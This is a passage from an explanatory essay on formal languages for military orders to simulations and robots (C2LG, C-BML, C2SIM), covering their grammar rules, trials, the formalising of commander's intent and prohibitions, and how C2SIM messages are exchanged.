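| Label | An identifier that other expressions can refer to | label_3_11 |
| Mod | A modifier, such as a formation or "as fast as possible" | None |

The general form is a pattern for the grammar's rules. Each task verb has its own rule, which is partly why the grammar is called "lexical". The verbs come from the NATO data model's list of tasks. In linguistics, a verb's frame is the set of phrases it requires or allows. The frame of "give", for example, has a giver, a gift and a receiver. De Reus and colleagues list four of the military frames, which differ as follows.

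| Verb | What the task acts on | Place | End time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Nothing | A route | Optional |
| Ambush | A person, unit or thing | A location | Optional |
| Assist | Another task | A location | Optional |
| Rest | Nothing | A location | Required |

These frames deal with the problems the five Ws left open. The grammar has no valid order for 1st Platoon to rest 2nd Platoon, because the rule for "rest" has no place for an affected unit. A platoon ordered to assist has to know what it is assisting, and the grammar identifies this by another task's label instead of a unit's name, so a program can look up where and when that task is happening. Requiring an end time for "rest" also makes sense, since the unit would otherwise have to wait for another order before doing anything else.

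The frames were still changing in 2009. The general rule in *Harmonizing BML Approaches* (Schade, Kunde and colleagues, 2009) makes the affected party optional. The paper's example is an order for a company to block at a line on the map, and it names no enemy. This is realistic, because a commander may want a road closed to whoever comes down it. But a parser can detect fewer omissions when a rule makes more parts optional.

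### Coordinating tasks in space and time

A complete order consists of any number of these basic expressions, followed by expressions that coordinate them. Spatial coordination covers the lines and areas that organise the operation, such as a boundary between two units. Temporal coordination relates the start or end of one task to the start or end of another. It needs separate rules because it involves two tasks, and it refers to each by its label.

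Take the first two tasks in the invented order to B Company. With made-up names for the units and places, and without the reasons, they might look like this:

```
seize  B-COY  1-PLT  ALDER-BRIDGE  at ALDER  start at H-HOUR  end nlt 0600  label-1
clear  B-COY  2-PLT  at NORTH-WOODS  start at H-HOUR  label-2
```

"Nlt" means "no later than". If the commander wanted the woods cleared before anyone approached the bridge, a temporal expression would specify that label-1 starts after label-2 ends. A reader of the English order would have to infer any such sequence from the situation or hear it in the briefing.

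The third task, "3rd Platoon waits in reserve", is harder because the rule requires a start time, and a reserve is kept for something that nobody has scheduled. De Reus and colleagues met the same difficulty with plans that officers wrote for a 2007 demonstration, where back-up tasks of the type "on order be prepared to support unit x" were among the parts that were difficult to convert. A commander can write the waiting as a task with a start time, but that line would not include the condition for committing the reserve.

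### The order to the Dutch brigade

In Schade and Hieb's example, the brigade has to march, defend, block and assist. Comparing the English with the formal text shows how each step of the translation affects the order.

*March.* The formal line in the 2008 paper is:

```
advance MND-West M_BDE13(NL) along DUCK start at Phase1A label_3_11;
```

The verb had been "march" in 2006. In military usage, a march moves troops from one place to another, while an advance usually means moving towards the enemy, so a simulation could use different formations and speeds for the two words. The phrase "along DUCK" satisfies the requirement for a route, but the order no longer gives an end point for the march. A program might reasonably take the brigade to the end of the route stored in its database, which would be wrong if the division wanted the brigade to stop earlier.

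The version sent to the simulations puts "Phase1A", which is not a clock time either, in a field for times relative to another task. The brigade can therefore start at the right moment only if its software can determine what Phase1A refers to and when it begins.

The brigade's order in English was to defend "in depth", which means placing forces in several layers so that an attacker who breaks through the first runs into the next. The formal text omits these words, although the grammar has modifiers that can describe how a unit should carry out a task. The omission is serious because a simulated brigade could put all its companies on one line and still obey the formal order, while its commander would probably consider the defence badly wrong.

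An order to *block* may need to name the force that must be kept from getting past. An officer reading the tasks in an operations order has already read about the enemy in the situation paragraph and can make the connection. The formal version had to use information from that paragraph to state the connection, which was only implicit in the English. This improved the order, provided that whoever made the connection chose the right enemy unit.

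The last verb, *assist*, must refer to another task. The writer of an English order can tell a brigade to assist its neighbour and leave the details to the two headquarters. In C2LG the writer has to choose one of the neighbour's labelled tasks. If the neighbour has three, the brigade will know which one matters, but it may have less reason to help with the other two.

The formal text leaves out every "why". De Reus and colleagues say they omitted it from their line to make the example clearer, and refer readers to the rule for command intent in a paper by Hieb and Schade (2007). But the "Why" is compulsory, because it has no brackets in the general rule or in the rule for "advance". The example in Schade and colleagues' 2009 slides lacks one too. Under a strict reading of the rules, the parser should reject both model orders. The omission is excusable in a teaching example, but it also suggests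 that the "why" was the easiest part to do without when the aim was to make a simulated unit move.

### How the parser reads a line

The parser depends on two features of the language, which Schade and colleagues describe. The parts of an expression always come in the same order, and the phrases for where, when and why begin with keywords. Their example, shown here without the label at its end, is an order from a battalion to one of its companies:

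```
block BTL COY-A at phase line Tulip start nlt time_point_0
```

The parser begins with "block" and selects the rule for that verb. The next two names must be the tasker and the taskee. "At" opens the phrase for the place, which consists of a type of feature ("phase line", a line on the map used to control movement) and its name ("Tulip"). "Start" opens the phrase for the time, and the label that follows identifies the whole task. Another name between "COY-A" and "at" would have been the affected party.

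This first step produces a tree, with the whole order at the top, the main phrases below it and the individual words at the bottom. The software then works out the role of each phrase and gives it the matching tag in an XML message. For the Dutch brigade, the taskee goes into an element called "TaskeeWho" and the route into one called "RouteWhere". Simulations receive only this XML version.

De Reus and colleagues thought the five Ws were a good set of roles, but preferred the computer scientist John Sowa's "thematic roles", which can distinguish, for example, a movement's destination from its path. This distinction would have helped with the Dutch brigade's order, which gave a path but lost the destination.

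Since the tasker and taskee have no keywords, the parser can distinguish them only by position. If someone swaps "BTL" and "COY-A", the sentence is still grammatical, but the company is ordering its own battalion to block.

### Names and the data model

The formal lines refer to units and places only by name, so Schade and colleagues point out that every name must be unique and known to all the systems that exchange orders, or communication will fail. De Reus and colleagues print the Dutch brigade's name as "M_BDE13(NL)" in the formal line of its order and as "M_BDE13(NLD)" in the XML version on the next page. A program that compares names letter by letter would treat these as two brigades, though a person would recognize them as one. The software may have converted one name into the other on purpose, or somebody may have made a slip.

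The grammar also arranges information differently from the underlying NATO data model. In C2LG, the task to "block" and its start time are separate phrases. The data model puts the verb and the planned start in the same record, and links them to the phase line through a chain of other records for actions, locations and features. These links do not form a tree. Translating an order into the data model therefore requires information that the C2LG sentence does not contain.

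This mismatch arose from two ways of designing BML. Schade and Hieb started from doctrine and asked what officers need to say, while Tolk started from the data model, arguing that a system can interpret only what its data model can represent. Both camps agreed that orders should use the NATO model's vocabulary and be expressible in XML, with a schema derived from a grammar.

In 2009, Schade, Hieb and Tolk proposed a compromise. C2LG's rules would determine the main phrases of an order, and a package of data from the model would fill each phrase. Instead of just the name "Tulip", the phrase for the place would contain a full record of the line, including its type and location. This would preserve the structure that officers expect and prevent confusion between two lines called Tulip. However, the message would be longer, and people could not easily read it without an editor. Readability by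 both people and machines was one of the reasons for having an order language.

### Trying the grammar in 2007

NATO's MSG-048 group tried out the grammar in a 2007 demonstration. In the scenario, the commander of a multinational brigade had to secure an airport with two of three battalions. The commander had already chosen the American battalion, and the Dutch and Norwegian battalions each wrote a plan so that simulations could help the commander choose between them.

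The Dutch C2 system held its plan as a free-text document and a map overlay. De Reus and colleagues write that the necessary information "is there, but cannot be extracted automatically". Their converter ignored the text and took the tasks, units and lines from the overlay, so the formal order it produced was incomplete. The converter passed this order to the German editor, which Schade's institute had built on the grammar. The editor checked the order and required the user to supply whatever was missing. In the demonstration scenarios, the overlay supplied all the tasks, and the commander only had to choose which units would perform them.

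The Norwegian plan also went through the editor, but the developers had first put it into the C2 system's database with hand-written scripts, which they admit would be impractical for normal use. The third C2 system, from the US, had its own module for producing BML, so the editor checked orders from two of the three countries.

Officers' plans needed only minor changes to fit the language, and the developers connected the systems in a few months. These are good results for the grammar, although the researchers chose the scenario and wrote only the simplest part of an order in C2LG. However, the developers had time to implement only some of the task verbs in the simulations, and each simulation followed its own country's doctrine, so a commander could not give every order the language allowed.

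The demonstration also could not start task B after task A had finished, although C2LG has a rule for expressing this sequence. The simulations did not yet send reports back, so a person or scheduling program outside them could not tell when task A was over.

### Well-formed orders and sound orders

A grammatical order contains a verb from the agreed list, the parts that this verb requires and no parts that it forbids, all in places where a program can find them. Checking the grammar therefore catches mistakes that the player/controllers who once retyped orders into simulations had to notice themselves, such as an order to support that did not name a unit.

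An order can follow the grammar and still be unsound. The grammar accepts an order to advance 200 kilometres in an hour, or to attack the strongest part of the enemy's line when an open flank lies beside it. An order to ambush a column of refugees has the same structure as an order to ambush a column of tanks, since the affected party is a name in both cases and the parser does not need information about what the name refers to.

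Schade and Hieb also proposed that software check orders for consistency, such as whether the tasker has authority over the taskee. That check would catch a company giving orders to its own battalion. De Reus and colleagues report only a check for missing information in the 2007 editor. They describe no test of the tasker's authority or the taskee's ability to do the task.

Such checks would need a separate program with access to other data. A context-free rule expands each phrase without regard to its neighbours, so in general it cannot ensure that a label in one expression matches a label elsewhere in the order. The grammars of programming languages have the same limitation. They determine whether a line of code has the right form, and the compiler separately checks that every name in it refers to something the programmer has defined.

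The authority check is one of the easier ones because armies keep lists of which unit belongs to which, but the list has to be current. The plans in the 2007 demonstration moved units from one commander to another during the operation, which de Reus and colleagues also found challenging. A program with an outdated list would reject a valid order from a unit's new commander and accept an invalid order from the old one.

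Checking feasibility requires more data and some calculation. To check a march, a program needs the length of the route, its end point, the speed of the slowest vehicle and the state of the roads. The Dutch brigade's formal order lacked an end point. To check the order to ambush, the program would need to know who is in the column. A reconnaissance report might supply this, but it could be wrong or several hours old.

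## Putting purpose, end state and prohibitions into a formal language

The formal order to the Dutch brigade listed four tasks but gave no reasons for them, although the grammar made a reason compulsory. Hieb and Schade were already working on this problem, and in 2007 they extended C2LG with a rule for the commander's intent, so that an order could include a purpose and an end state as data. Other researchers then tried to link intent to tasks, to have software agents act on formal orders, and to work out how to express prohibitions in a formal language.

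### A rule for the commander's intent

Hieb and Schade argued in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* (2007) that NATO's data model could not by itself express a commander's goals. They based their own rules on Lexical Functional Grammar, a linguistic theory in which a sentence must be complete, with every part its verb requires, and coherent, with no part the verb does not allow.

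Borgers, Spaans and colleagues, in *Using a Command and Control Language to Simulate Operations* (2008), give the grammar's top rule, which covers the third paragraph of an operations order:

```
S → CI OB* C_Sp* C_T*
```

This puts the command intent, "CI", before the basic orders and the expressions that coordinate them. "CI" has no brackets or asterisk, so every order needs exactly one. The intent therefore covers the whole operation, while the "Why" in a basic order gives the reason for one task. In the order to B Company, the reason for seizing the bridge is 2nd Battalion's crossing, and the intent is the sentence that begins "I want".

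Hieb and Schade divided intent into an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state, the same three parts the US Army's field manual listed. The expanded purpose is the wider reason for the operation, and key tasks are what the force must do whichever plan it follows.

Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, a set of slides from the Swedish defence company Saab, works through an example set in Sweden. The commander wants Skavsta airport to be open to friendly aircraft and out of reach of direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars. Two of the formal lines, without their map coordinates, are:

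```
Status-Report own status-general APOD Operational
    SKAVSTA airport
    start at Date-Time-5 Fact label-ES2.1

No Event-Report NKN Mortar-Fire label-ES2.2
    SKAVSTA airport
    start at Date-Time-5 Fact label-ES2.3
```

These lines follow the grammar's rules for reports. A status report normally describes the current situation, but here the same form describes the situation the commander wants at a future time. The end state is in effect a list of the reports the commander hopes to receive. The first line describes the airport where the force arrives ("APOD") as friendly and operational. "Fact" is the degree of certainty. The second line rules out mortar fire by an unknown party against the subject of "label-ES2.2", a line about friendly aircraft operating from Skavsta.

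Reusing the report rules was a clever choice because it lets software compare the end state with incoming reports. If B Company's order had a line placing 2nd Battalion on the north bank by noon and the bridge then blew up, a program could detect that the task had failed but the end state might still be reachable, though it would still need a way to find a ford.

The translation also weakened what the commander wanted. The English version requires that the enemy be unable to hit the airport, but the formal version requires only that nobody reports mortar fire there. An enemy mortar team within range that has not yet fired would meet the formal requirement, but no commander would call that airport safe. The slides also omit direct fire and missiles, perhaps only to keep the example short. Losing "unable" is more serious because a report describes what someone has observed, while this part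 of the end state concerns what the enemy could do next.

Gustavsson writes the rule with round brackets around the purpose and the key tasks. If the brackets have their usual meaning in C2LG, both parts are optional and a commander can give an end state without a purpose, as the Swedish example does.

### From the end state back to an action

Gustavsson and Hieb developed the Operations Intent and Effects Model to show how intent relates to the rest of an order. The model connects six main elements.

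1. A decision-maker (a commander with a staff) perceives the *initial state*, usually through a description that others have prepared.
2. The decision-maker forms an *intent*, which describes the desired end state.
3. The decision-maker issues an *order*, which describes actions, effects or both, and states the intent explicitly.
4. The *actions* cause *effects*.
5. The effects together produce the *end state*.

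Events run down this list, but a planner works backwards from the end state. To keep the airport open, someone has to suppress the mortars, and a planner looks for actions that would have this effect. Gustavsson gives a rule for writing down each candidate:

```
Effect → Why Verb Affected Executer Likelihood Label
```

The "Why" is the desired effect, the verb is the action, and the likelihood is the chance that the action has that effect. The slides list six ways to suppress the mortar fire, pairing each of three actions against an enemy company with each of two friendly forces that could carry it out.

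| Action against the enemy company | By a mechanised infantry company | By two Gripen fighter aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A program that picked the highest number would send the aircraft to destroy the company. Gustavsson therefore adds a fourth part to intent, "expressives", which describe the commander's style. If the commander has set "use of power and force" to "low", and doctrine ranks disrupting and diverting as less violent than destroying, the program can discard the first row. The best remaining choice, at 60 per cent, is for the infantry to disrupt the enemy.

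This goes further than the 2007 rule, because a program could use it to choose another action when the first fails. But the choice depends on the percentages, and Gustavsson does not explain where they come from. The likelihood of disrupting a company depends on the ground, the weather and what the company is doing, so a staff would have to keep revising the table as the battle changed.

The other expressives include risk taking, diplomacy, creativity, norms and ethics. Ethics is an odd entry in a list of personal styles. Some commanders accept more risk than others, and software could reasonably adjust its choices to suit them. But a ban on shelling a village should apply whatever the commander's style, and expressing it as a setting from low to high would make it look like another preference.

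Gustavsson distinguishes the intent of one commander from "command intent", which commanders and staffs at several levels work out together. In *The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, Gustavsson and Hieb (2013) expected future forces to mix humans with robots, and argued that people and software would both have to interpret a shared command intent. Gustavsson's doctoral thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, reports a series of demonstrations in which C2 systems and simulators represented, exchanged, displayed and executed intent. These show that software can process the notation. Testing whether the notation helps anyone when a plan fails would require an experiment like Shattuck's with the company commanders.

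### Software agents in a Dutch simulation

Borgers and colleagues came closer to such a test at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They connected C2LG to Kibowi, a simulation that the Dutch army used to train commanders and their staffs, and wrote agents to play the commanders. An agent is a program with goals, beliefs about its surroundings, and rules for choosing plans. Eight of the agents commanded one unit each, including a company headquarters, a reconnaissance section, a mortar group and a howitzer platoon. A ninth translated between BML messages and Kibowi, which simulated the units' movement and fire.

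In the scenario, the company's agent sent the reconnaissance section to search the western part of the area and report any vehicles while avoiding a fight. When the section spotted an enemy, its agent stopped and reported. The company's agent then either sent the section another way or approved artillery fire, and a fire support agent chose between mortars and howitzers according to the target's type and position. Once the fire had destroyed or immobilised the vehicle, the section moved on. The agents exchanged all these messages in BML, and no human operator intervened. In some runs the enemy reacted too quickly, and the section had to fight and usually lost.

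The agents could act directly on only a few simple orders, such as "move" with a route and a start time. The ninth agent had an action in Kibowi for each of these, but none for "reconnaissance", because there are many ways to do it. The NATO data model defines the term in English, and Borgers and colleagues remark that "our agents understand neither English nor doctrine", so people had to translate the doctrine into rules. All the command agents shared 14 general rules. The company's agent had another 11 and the reconnaissance section's had nine. One useful rule let an agent refuse a task its unit could not do and message the tasker.

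The team likened programming by goals to mission command, but their sample code resembles it only partly. In the code, an agent has the goal of defending a certain building at 1300. If its unit is idle and far away, one rule makes it advance to the building, and if the unit is idle and nearby, another makes it hold its position. The agent finds its own route, but its "goal" is just the task, with a target, a place and a time. The goal doesn't include the reason for defending the building, so these two rules would still send the unit to defend the site even if the enemy had flattened the building.

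Borgers and colleagues expected later versions of C2LG to handle the commander's intent better. In their runs, the company's agent started as if it had just received a plan from a C2 system, so people had already interpreted the intent, first when they set up the plan and again when they wrote the rules. The researchers also do not show how the instruction to avoid a fight reached the section's agent. The tasking rule has no specific part for a prohibition, so a programmer may well have put it into the agent's rules, where an officer reading the order would not see it.

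### Prohibitions and goals of avoidance

*Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) calls such a prohibition a "negative task", for example "do not cross phase line alpha". The paper argues that when one machine gives orders to another, the sender has to state each constraint specifically as a task so that the receiver can handle it.

Negative tasks, such as the invented order's ban on going north of the railway line, do not fit C2LG's tasking rule well. The rule has one taskee, but this ban applies to the whole company. The ban also continues until someone lifts it, whereas an ordinary task ends when the unit has done it. Finally, the commander can permit exceptions, so a program would need to recognise a message that grants permission.

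Tolk and colleagues distinguish goals of accomplishment from goals of avoidance, and observe that the distinction seems trivial to people but has large consequences for systems. The order "March from A to B avoiding area C" contains one of each. A program can check the first by looking at where the unit is at the end of the march. It has to check the second throughout the march, because a unit that reaches B by driving through C has disobeyed the order.

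To combine the two kinds, Tolk and colleagues point to utility functions, which turn several measures into a single score. An earlier project had used such functions to evaluate more than 70,000 simulation runs of a defensive battle, based on how many enemy units the defenders put out of action and how few broke through. A single score is sensible for comparing defences but risky for legal or moral prohibitions, because gains elsewhere can outweigh a violation. If crossing area C subtracts 10 points but lets the unit arrive an hour early, which adds 15, the program will choose to cross. A designer can avoid this by rejecting every plan that enters C and scoring only the rest, but someone has to decide which prohibitions to handle this way.

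The sender and receiver also need to use the same formula for success. Two systems that agree on the definition of a breakthrough battle can reach opposite results for the same battle if one calculates success from the forces remaining in the objective area and the other from the ratio of combat power at the end. Similarly, a system can use a condition such as "the logistical situation is sufficient" only after someone has turned it into amounts of fuel and ammunition, which vary with the terrain, the weather and the enemy.

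### Preparing for events

To handle events during an operation, Tolk and colleagues propose a decision matrix. Each entry links a current activity and an event to the activity that should follow. In their example, a unit is answering a call for artillery fire when a second call arrives, so it compares the two and responds to the one with higher priority. The matrix would also hold the rules of engagement and relevant doctrine, which C2 systems of the time stored as free text. Part of a matrix for 1st Platoon might look like this.

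| Current activity | Event | Next activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the bridge | The enemy blows up the bridge | Search for a ford and report |
| Moving to the bridge | Villagers fill the road | Halt and ask the company commander |
| Holding the bridge | The enemy fires from the village | Take cover and return aimed rifle fire |

With the first row in its orders, a machine could cope with the blown bridge without being told the purpose. An officer could also read the matrix beforehand and object to a response, which is difficult when the same choices are written into a program's code. But the matrix covers only events that somebody has thought of. Ten activities and twenty events make 200 combinations to consider, and armies rely on intent because something else may happen.

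Nelson's orders before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 included something like a catch-all row. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) recounts that Nelson gave his captains substantial authority instead of requiring them to obey every signal flag from his ship. A captain who could not see or understand the signals could do no great wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. A formal language could express that condition and response in one line. That was enough for Nelson's captains because they knew how to fight once they were alongside, when to break off and what to do with an enemy that surrendered.

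Tolk and colleagues point out that two systems may have different rules of engagement for the same situation, so the people connecting them must decide whether the tasker specifies the rules or the receiver follows its own. Nobody reported settling this for the French and Spanish systems at Manassas.

Even a complete order cannot determine what the receiver does with it. Each simulation has its own built-in sequence of states and responses, and Tolk and colleagues conclude that C-BML "does not and cannot mandate" how a system implements a plan. They recommend deriving a state-transition diagram from the decision matrix and comparing it with the receiving system's own. For a robot, this would mean testing before the operation whether its responses match those in the order. This test matters most for a robot that cannot plan, because the sender has to break the task into steps for it and may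 lose the purpose in doing so.

### Intent that nobody writes down

The difficulty so far has been formally expressing what a commander has already put into words. Pigeau and McCann's comparison of intent to an iceberg suggests a harder problem, because formalising every sentence of the intent paragraph would still not capture what the commander leaves unstated.

*Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) describes how workers who want to slow down a factory without striking can "work to rule", doing exactly what their written duties require and nothing else. Production suffers because factories depend on people solving small problems that no rule covers. A machine that has only its explicit orders always works to rule.

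Pigeau and McCann's definitions make the objection stronger. Command is the creative expression of human will needed to accomplish a mission, while control consists of the structures and processes that support command, including plans and rules of engagement. A platoon commander who passes on an order unchanged is controlling, and commands only when interpreting the order and adapting it to the situation. They also assume that "only humans command". On this view, BML belongs to control. It can transmit a commander's decision, but the creative work of adapting that decision has to happen outside the language.

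Part of the argument assumes that only humans can be creative, which looks less plausible now than it did in 2002. The point about unwritten knowledge does not depend on that assumption, because a machine that could invent a brilliant way across the river might still use the villagers as cover if nothing in its orders or training discouraged this.

*How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017) attributes part of the problem to commanders. People tend to state their intent vaguely, leave assumptions unspoken and interpret priorities in ways that suit them. The paper predicts that they will also find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as formal and specific as intelligent machines require. If so, a better notation will not help much unless officers have the time and patience to use it.

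Some who want to formalise intent respond by writing more of it down. Gustavsson's expressives attempt to record things like a commander's attitude to risk, which a subordinate normally learns over years of service without being told. A formal language can make more of these unstated assumptions explicit, and new members of a coalition staff might benefit as much as machines do. But people can write down only the assumptions they have noticed, and they often notice one only when somebody else breaks it.

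*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) sets a lower requirement. It accepts that a machine cannot match a human's subjective understanding, but argues that the machine can have a "functional model" of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent. The commander needs enough confidence in that model to delegate a task within set bounds. Bunker (2020) had answered "yes and no" to whether the principle of commander's intent could apply to machines, and the 2026 paper changes the answer to "yes". It gives a vignette in which mission settings, risk thresholds and failsafe procedures shape what an autonomous ground vehicle does. The vignette shows how such a vehicle ought to work, but provides no evidence of how often one would respond as its commander wished.

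The second reply is better. A vehicle that carries water along a known road and stops when something unexpected happens doesn't need to share an officer's outlook. But the reply gets weaker as the commander delegates more, because bounds written in advance have the same gap as the decision matrix. Stopping is also not always safe. A vehicle that halts on the only bridge while a battalion is trying to cross defeats the commander's purpose even though it stays within its bounds.

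### How much of this reached the standard

The rule for intent was part of the grammar, which SISO had left for the second phase of C-BML. In March 2009, Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues presented their model to SISO in *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism*, as a contribution to C-BML and to the scenario format MSDL. Their co-author Curtis Blais had also worked on the paper about negative tasks and on SISO's specification for the first phase, so the people drafting the standard knew of these ideas.

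Heffner and Gupton's *Implementing a Standards Development Framework for the Coalition Battle Management Language* reports that when the first phase was nearly ready, the second-phase drafting group was still proposing a framework to identify and track requirements for the next major version. The 2014 standard covered only the first phase, so it contained neither the formal rule for intent nor the model of intent and effects. SISO had standardised the approach based on a data model, which Hieb and Schade had argued in 2007 was not expressive enough for a commander's intent.

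Work on formalising intent continued outside C-BML. *Meaningful Human Command* uses Onto4MAT, an ontology from academic research for teams of people and autonomous agents, to express constraints and intent in machine-readable form. This may suggest that C2SIM had not provided a ready-made alternative by 2026, although researchers often prefer their own tools.

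## C2SIM, the current standard for orders to simulations and robots

SISO commissioned a successor to C-BML in September 2014, five months after the date on the C-BML standard. The successor, C2SIM, came out in 2020 and also replaces MSDL, the file format for describing a scenario. C2SIM therefore covers both the set-up of an exercise and the orders and reports that follow.

### Why SISO merged the two older standards

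MSG-085 had already made MSDL and C-BML work together by giving each unit an identifier that both could use. This made clear which unit an order was for, but the two standards still organised information differently. MSDL sorted a scenario into categories such as sides, organisations and map overlays, while C-BML used NATO's data model and the five Ws. An MSDL file had to list the sides in a conflict but not their units, so a valid file might not contain any units that a C-BML order could be addressed to. The German research organisation Fraunhofer acknowledged in 2019 slides that using the two together "turned out to be difficult".

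*Command and Control System to Simulation System Interoperation* (Pullen, Corner and colleagues, 2019) gives two further reasons. C-BML defined the components of orders and reports but not complete messages, so each project had to assemble its own. It also mainly covered land manoeuvre, so an air force or navy would have had to extend it greatly.

The SISO group began with a data model in UML, a notation for software design diagrams, and had separate teams for the model, for initialisation, and for tasking and reporting. In spring 2017 the modelling team decided UML was too limited. The group switched to an ontology and merged the teams to work on one model. SISO had once planned an ontology as the third phase of C-BML, after a grammar. Pullen and colleagues describe the ontology at length but mention no counterpart to C2LG's separate rule for each task verb. The ontology can specify how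 many times an element may appear in a message, such as exactly once or at least once.

### Core, military and land layers

C2SIM's ontology has layers. Each one imports the layer below and adds to it without changing it.

| Layer | What it contains | Example from B Company's operation |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The structure of messages, set-up data, actions, and the units and objects involved | 1st Platoon, the bridge, the task of seizing it |
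| Standard Military Extension (SMX) | Sides, codes for types of unit and equipment, detailed observations | A report of thirty enemy soldiers in the woods |
| Land Operations Extension (LOX) | Plans divided into phases | Clearing the woods before taking the bridge |

The group kept the core general enough for police forces and emergency services to use. The core separates actors from other physical objects. An actor can perform tasks, issue orders and send reports, so 1st Platoon is an actor and the bridge is not. The definition doesn't require an actor to be human, so a program could give orders as well as carry them out.

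The phases in the land extension fill a gap in the older order languages. A phase can contain smaller phases, so one plan can cover a battalion and its companies. It can start at a named event, when another phase ends, or when someone sends an order. The last option suits 3rd Platoon, whose wait in reserve was hard to express in C2LG. C2SIM also has the reports that the 2007 demonstration of C2LG lacked, so a system can detect when a phase has ended.

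Developers convert the combined ontology into an XML schema with a conversion program, and systems then exchange XML messages that follow it. A project can load only the layers it needs, and two groups can write extensions at the same time without interfering. If an exercise needs both a land and an air extension, someone has to find and resolve any clashes by hand, such as two different ways of describing the same thing. Pullen and colleagues hoped that reasoning software would eventually help find these clashes.

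They also expected the ontology to let software draw inferences from what it received, but in 2019 this was still a plan, and they acknowledged that the ontology was not yet fully specified. C2SIM messages are XML, as C-BML's were. A program that uses only the schema receives a well-organised order without the inferences that an ontology makes possible.

### Setting up the exercise

Before anyone can send an order, all the systems need the same list of units and a record of which system is responsible for each. C2SIM has a fixed sequence of messages for sharing this information. In Pullen and colleagues' reference set-up, a controller starts each stage and a central server acts as the "marshaller", which collects the data from every system.

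1. *SubmitInitialization.* The controller asks every system for its data and names the marshaller.
2. *ObjectInitialization.* Each system sends its share. B Company's C2 system would supply the three platoons and the lines on the map, while the scenario's designers might add the terrain and the start time.
3. *ShareScenario.* On this command from the controller, the marshaller merges the contributions and sends the result to everyone. The merged message includes a table of which system runs which unit.
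4. *InitializationComplete.* Each simulation creates the units assigned to it, and every system reports that it is ready.
5. *StartScenario.* The exercise begins, and systems can ignore any set-up message that arrives later.

The set-up data include each unit's superiors and subordinates, so a simulation could check whether an order's sender commands the unit, as Schade and Hieb had wanted. But if 2nd Platoon moved to another battalion halfway through the exercise, a system that ignored late set-up messages would need another way to receive that update.

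### An order and the answers to it

Suppose B Company's commander orders 1st Platoon, played by a simulation, to seize the bridge. The outline below shows the order as a simplified C2SIM message. Its structure and field names come from Pullen and colleagues' paper and from the manual for George Mason University's C2SIM server, the GMU C4I and Cyber Center's *C2SIM Server Reference Implementation Documentation*. The values are invented, and the task is written in English, whereas a real message would use separate coded fields.

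```
C2SIMHeader
    sender                      B-COY-C2-SYSTEM
    receiver                    SIMULATION-1
    CommunicativeActTypeCode    Request
    MessageID                   message-0417
    ConversationID              conversation-0052
MessageBody
    DomainMessageBody (order)
        sender                  B Company
        receiver                1st Platoon
        Task                    seize the bridge at Alder by 0600
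```

The header's "communicative act" gives the type of message, an idea that SISO took from a language for software agents. A sender uses "Request" to ask for an answer and "Inform" only to pass on information. Each message has its own message ID and shares a conversation ID with related messages, so software can match a reply to the right order. The sender and receiver appear twice, as computer systems in the header and as actors in the body. An order can therefore still name the commander as its author when another headquarters' computer sends it.

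The company's C2 system submits the message to the server, which returns the status "OK" and a message number. The "OK" means only that the server has processed the message. The server then publishes the order to every subscribed system, and each system can filter out messages it does not need. The system simulating 1st Platoon receives the order and returns an "Accept" with the same conversation ID.

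That "Accept" doesn't necessarily mean the simulation has checked the order, though an officer could easily think so. The manual includes a sample program for developers who want to connect a simulation. It waits for a request, copies out the order and immediately sends "Accept" without examining the contents. The program is only a demonstration, and a developer can add checks before the reply, but a simulation built directly on it would accept an order to seize a bridge that no longer existed. The agents in the Dutch Kibowi trials could at least refuse a task that was beyond their unit. The sample program for the sender also has a small flaw, since it starts listening for the answer only after submitting the order, and a quick reply could arrive before then.

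Once the platoon is moving, the simulation sends position reports, and the server stores the latest position of every unit. A system that joins late can ask for the original set-up data with these positions filled in. In one example in the manual, the sender waited 4.756 seconds for the server's response, although the server spent only 0.010 seconds on the message. This example may not be typical, but it shows that supervision can be slow even when the server is fast.

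### Changing or cancelling the order

Suppose the enemy blows up the bridge at 0500. If the commander planned for this, the plan can already include the search for a ford as a phase that begins on an order, and a short message is enough to start it. The land extension thus offers a simple form of the decision matrix that Tolk and colleagues proposed, with the same limitation.

If nobody has prepared such a phase, the company sends 1st Platoon a new order. The conversation ID can connect it to the original, but the receiver cannot tell from the ID alone whether the new task replaces the old one or adds to it. A platoon leader who hears "find a ford" understands that the attack on the bridge is off, but a program needs either a field that cancels the first task or a rule that a later order always overrides an earlier one. Such a rule would be dangerous in other cases, because an order to send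 back the wounded, for example, should not cancel the defence of the bridge.

The server's manual lists commands to start, pause, stop and reset the scenario, but none to withdraw a single order. Pausing halts the whole exercise, which is convenient in training because the controller can then discuss what went wrong. A real vehicle would halt only if its own software braked in response to the command, and halting every vehicle because one has a bad order could be harmful. Another command is called "MagicMove", the usual term for moving a simulated unit to a new place without having it travel there. Commands like these suit a controller running an exercise better than a commander supervising machines in the field.

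### What the standard leaves open

C2SIM defines what a message can contain and what its parts mean, but lets developers decide how to carry messages and design each system. TNO's *C2SIM Specification* describes this as specifying "the 'what', not the 'how'". George Mason's server receives messages as web requests and sends them out over connections that stay open. Another server could use a different method, but a client written for one server would then need changes before it could communicate with the other.

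Servers also differ in how they check messages. Pullen and colleagues explain that full validation against the schema would slow down George Mason's server, so it checks only that the XML is well formed (that the opening and closing tags match, for example) and that required elements are present. TNO, the Dutch institute behind the Kibowi trials, validates messages against the schema in its own project. One server might therefore pass on an order with an unknown code in some field while another rejects it. Skipping full validation is reasonable in an exercise, where losing a few reports to a slow server may be worse than letting through an odd one. Full validation would matter more with armed robots, because acting on a misread order can kill people, which is worse than the delay from rejecting it.

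C2SIM makes it more likely that two simulations agree on which platoon and which bridge an order refers to. Its largest gap, like C-BML's, is that it doesn't standardise how the receiver carries out the order. Given the same order to 1st Platoon, one simulation may send the soldiers across open ground while the other keeps them in the trees.

### Identity, permission and rules of engagement

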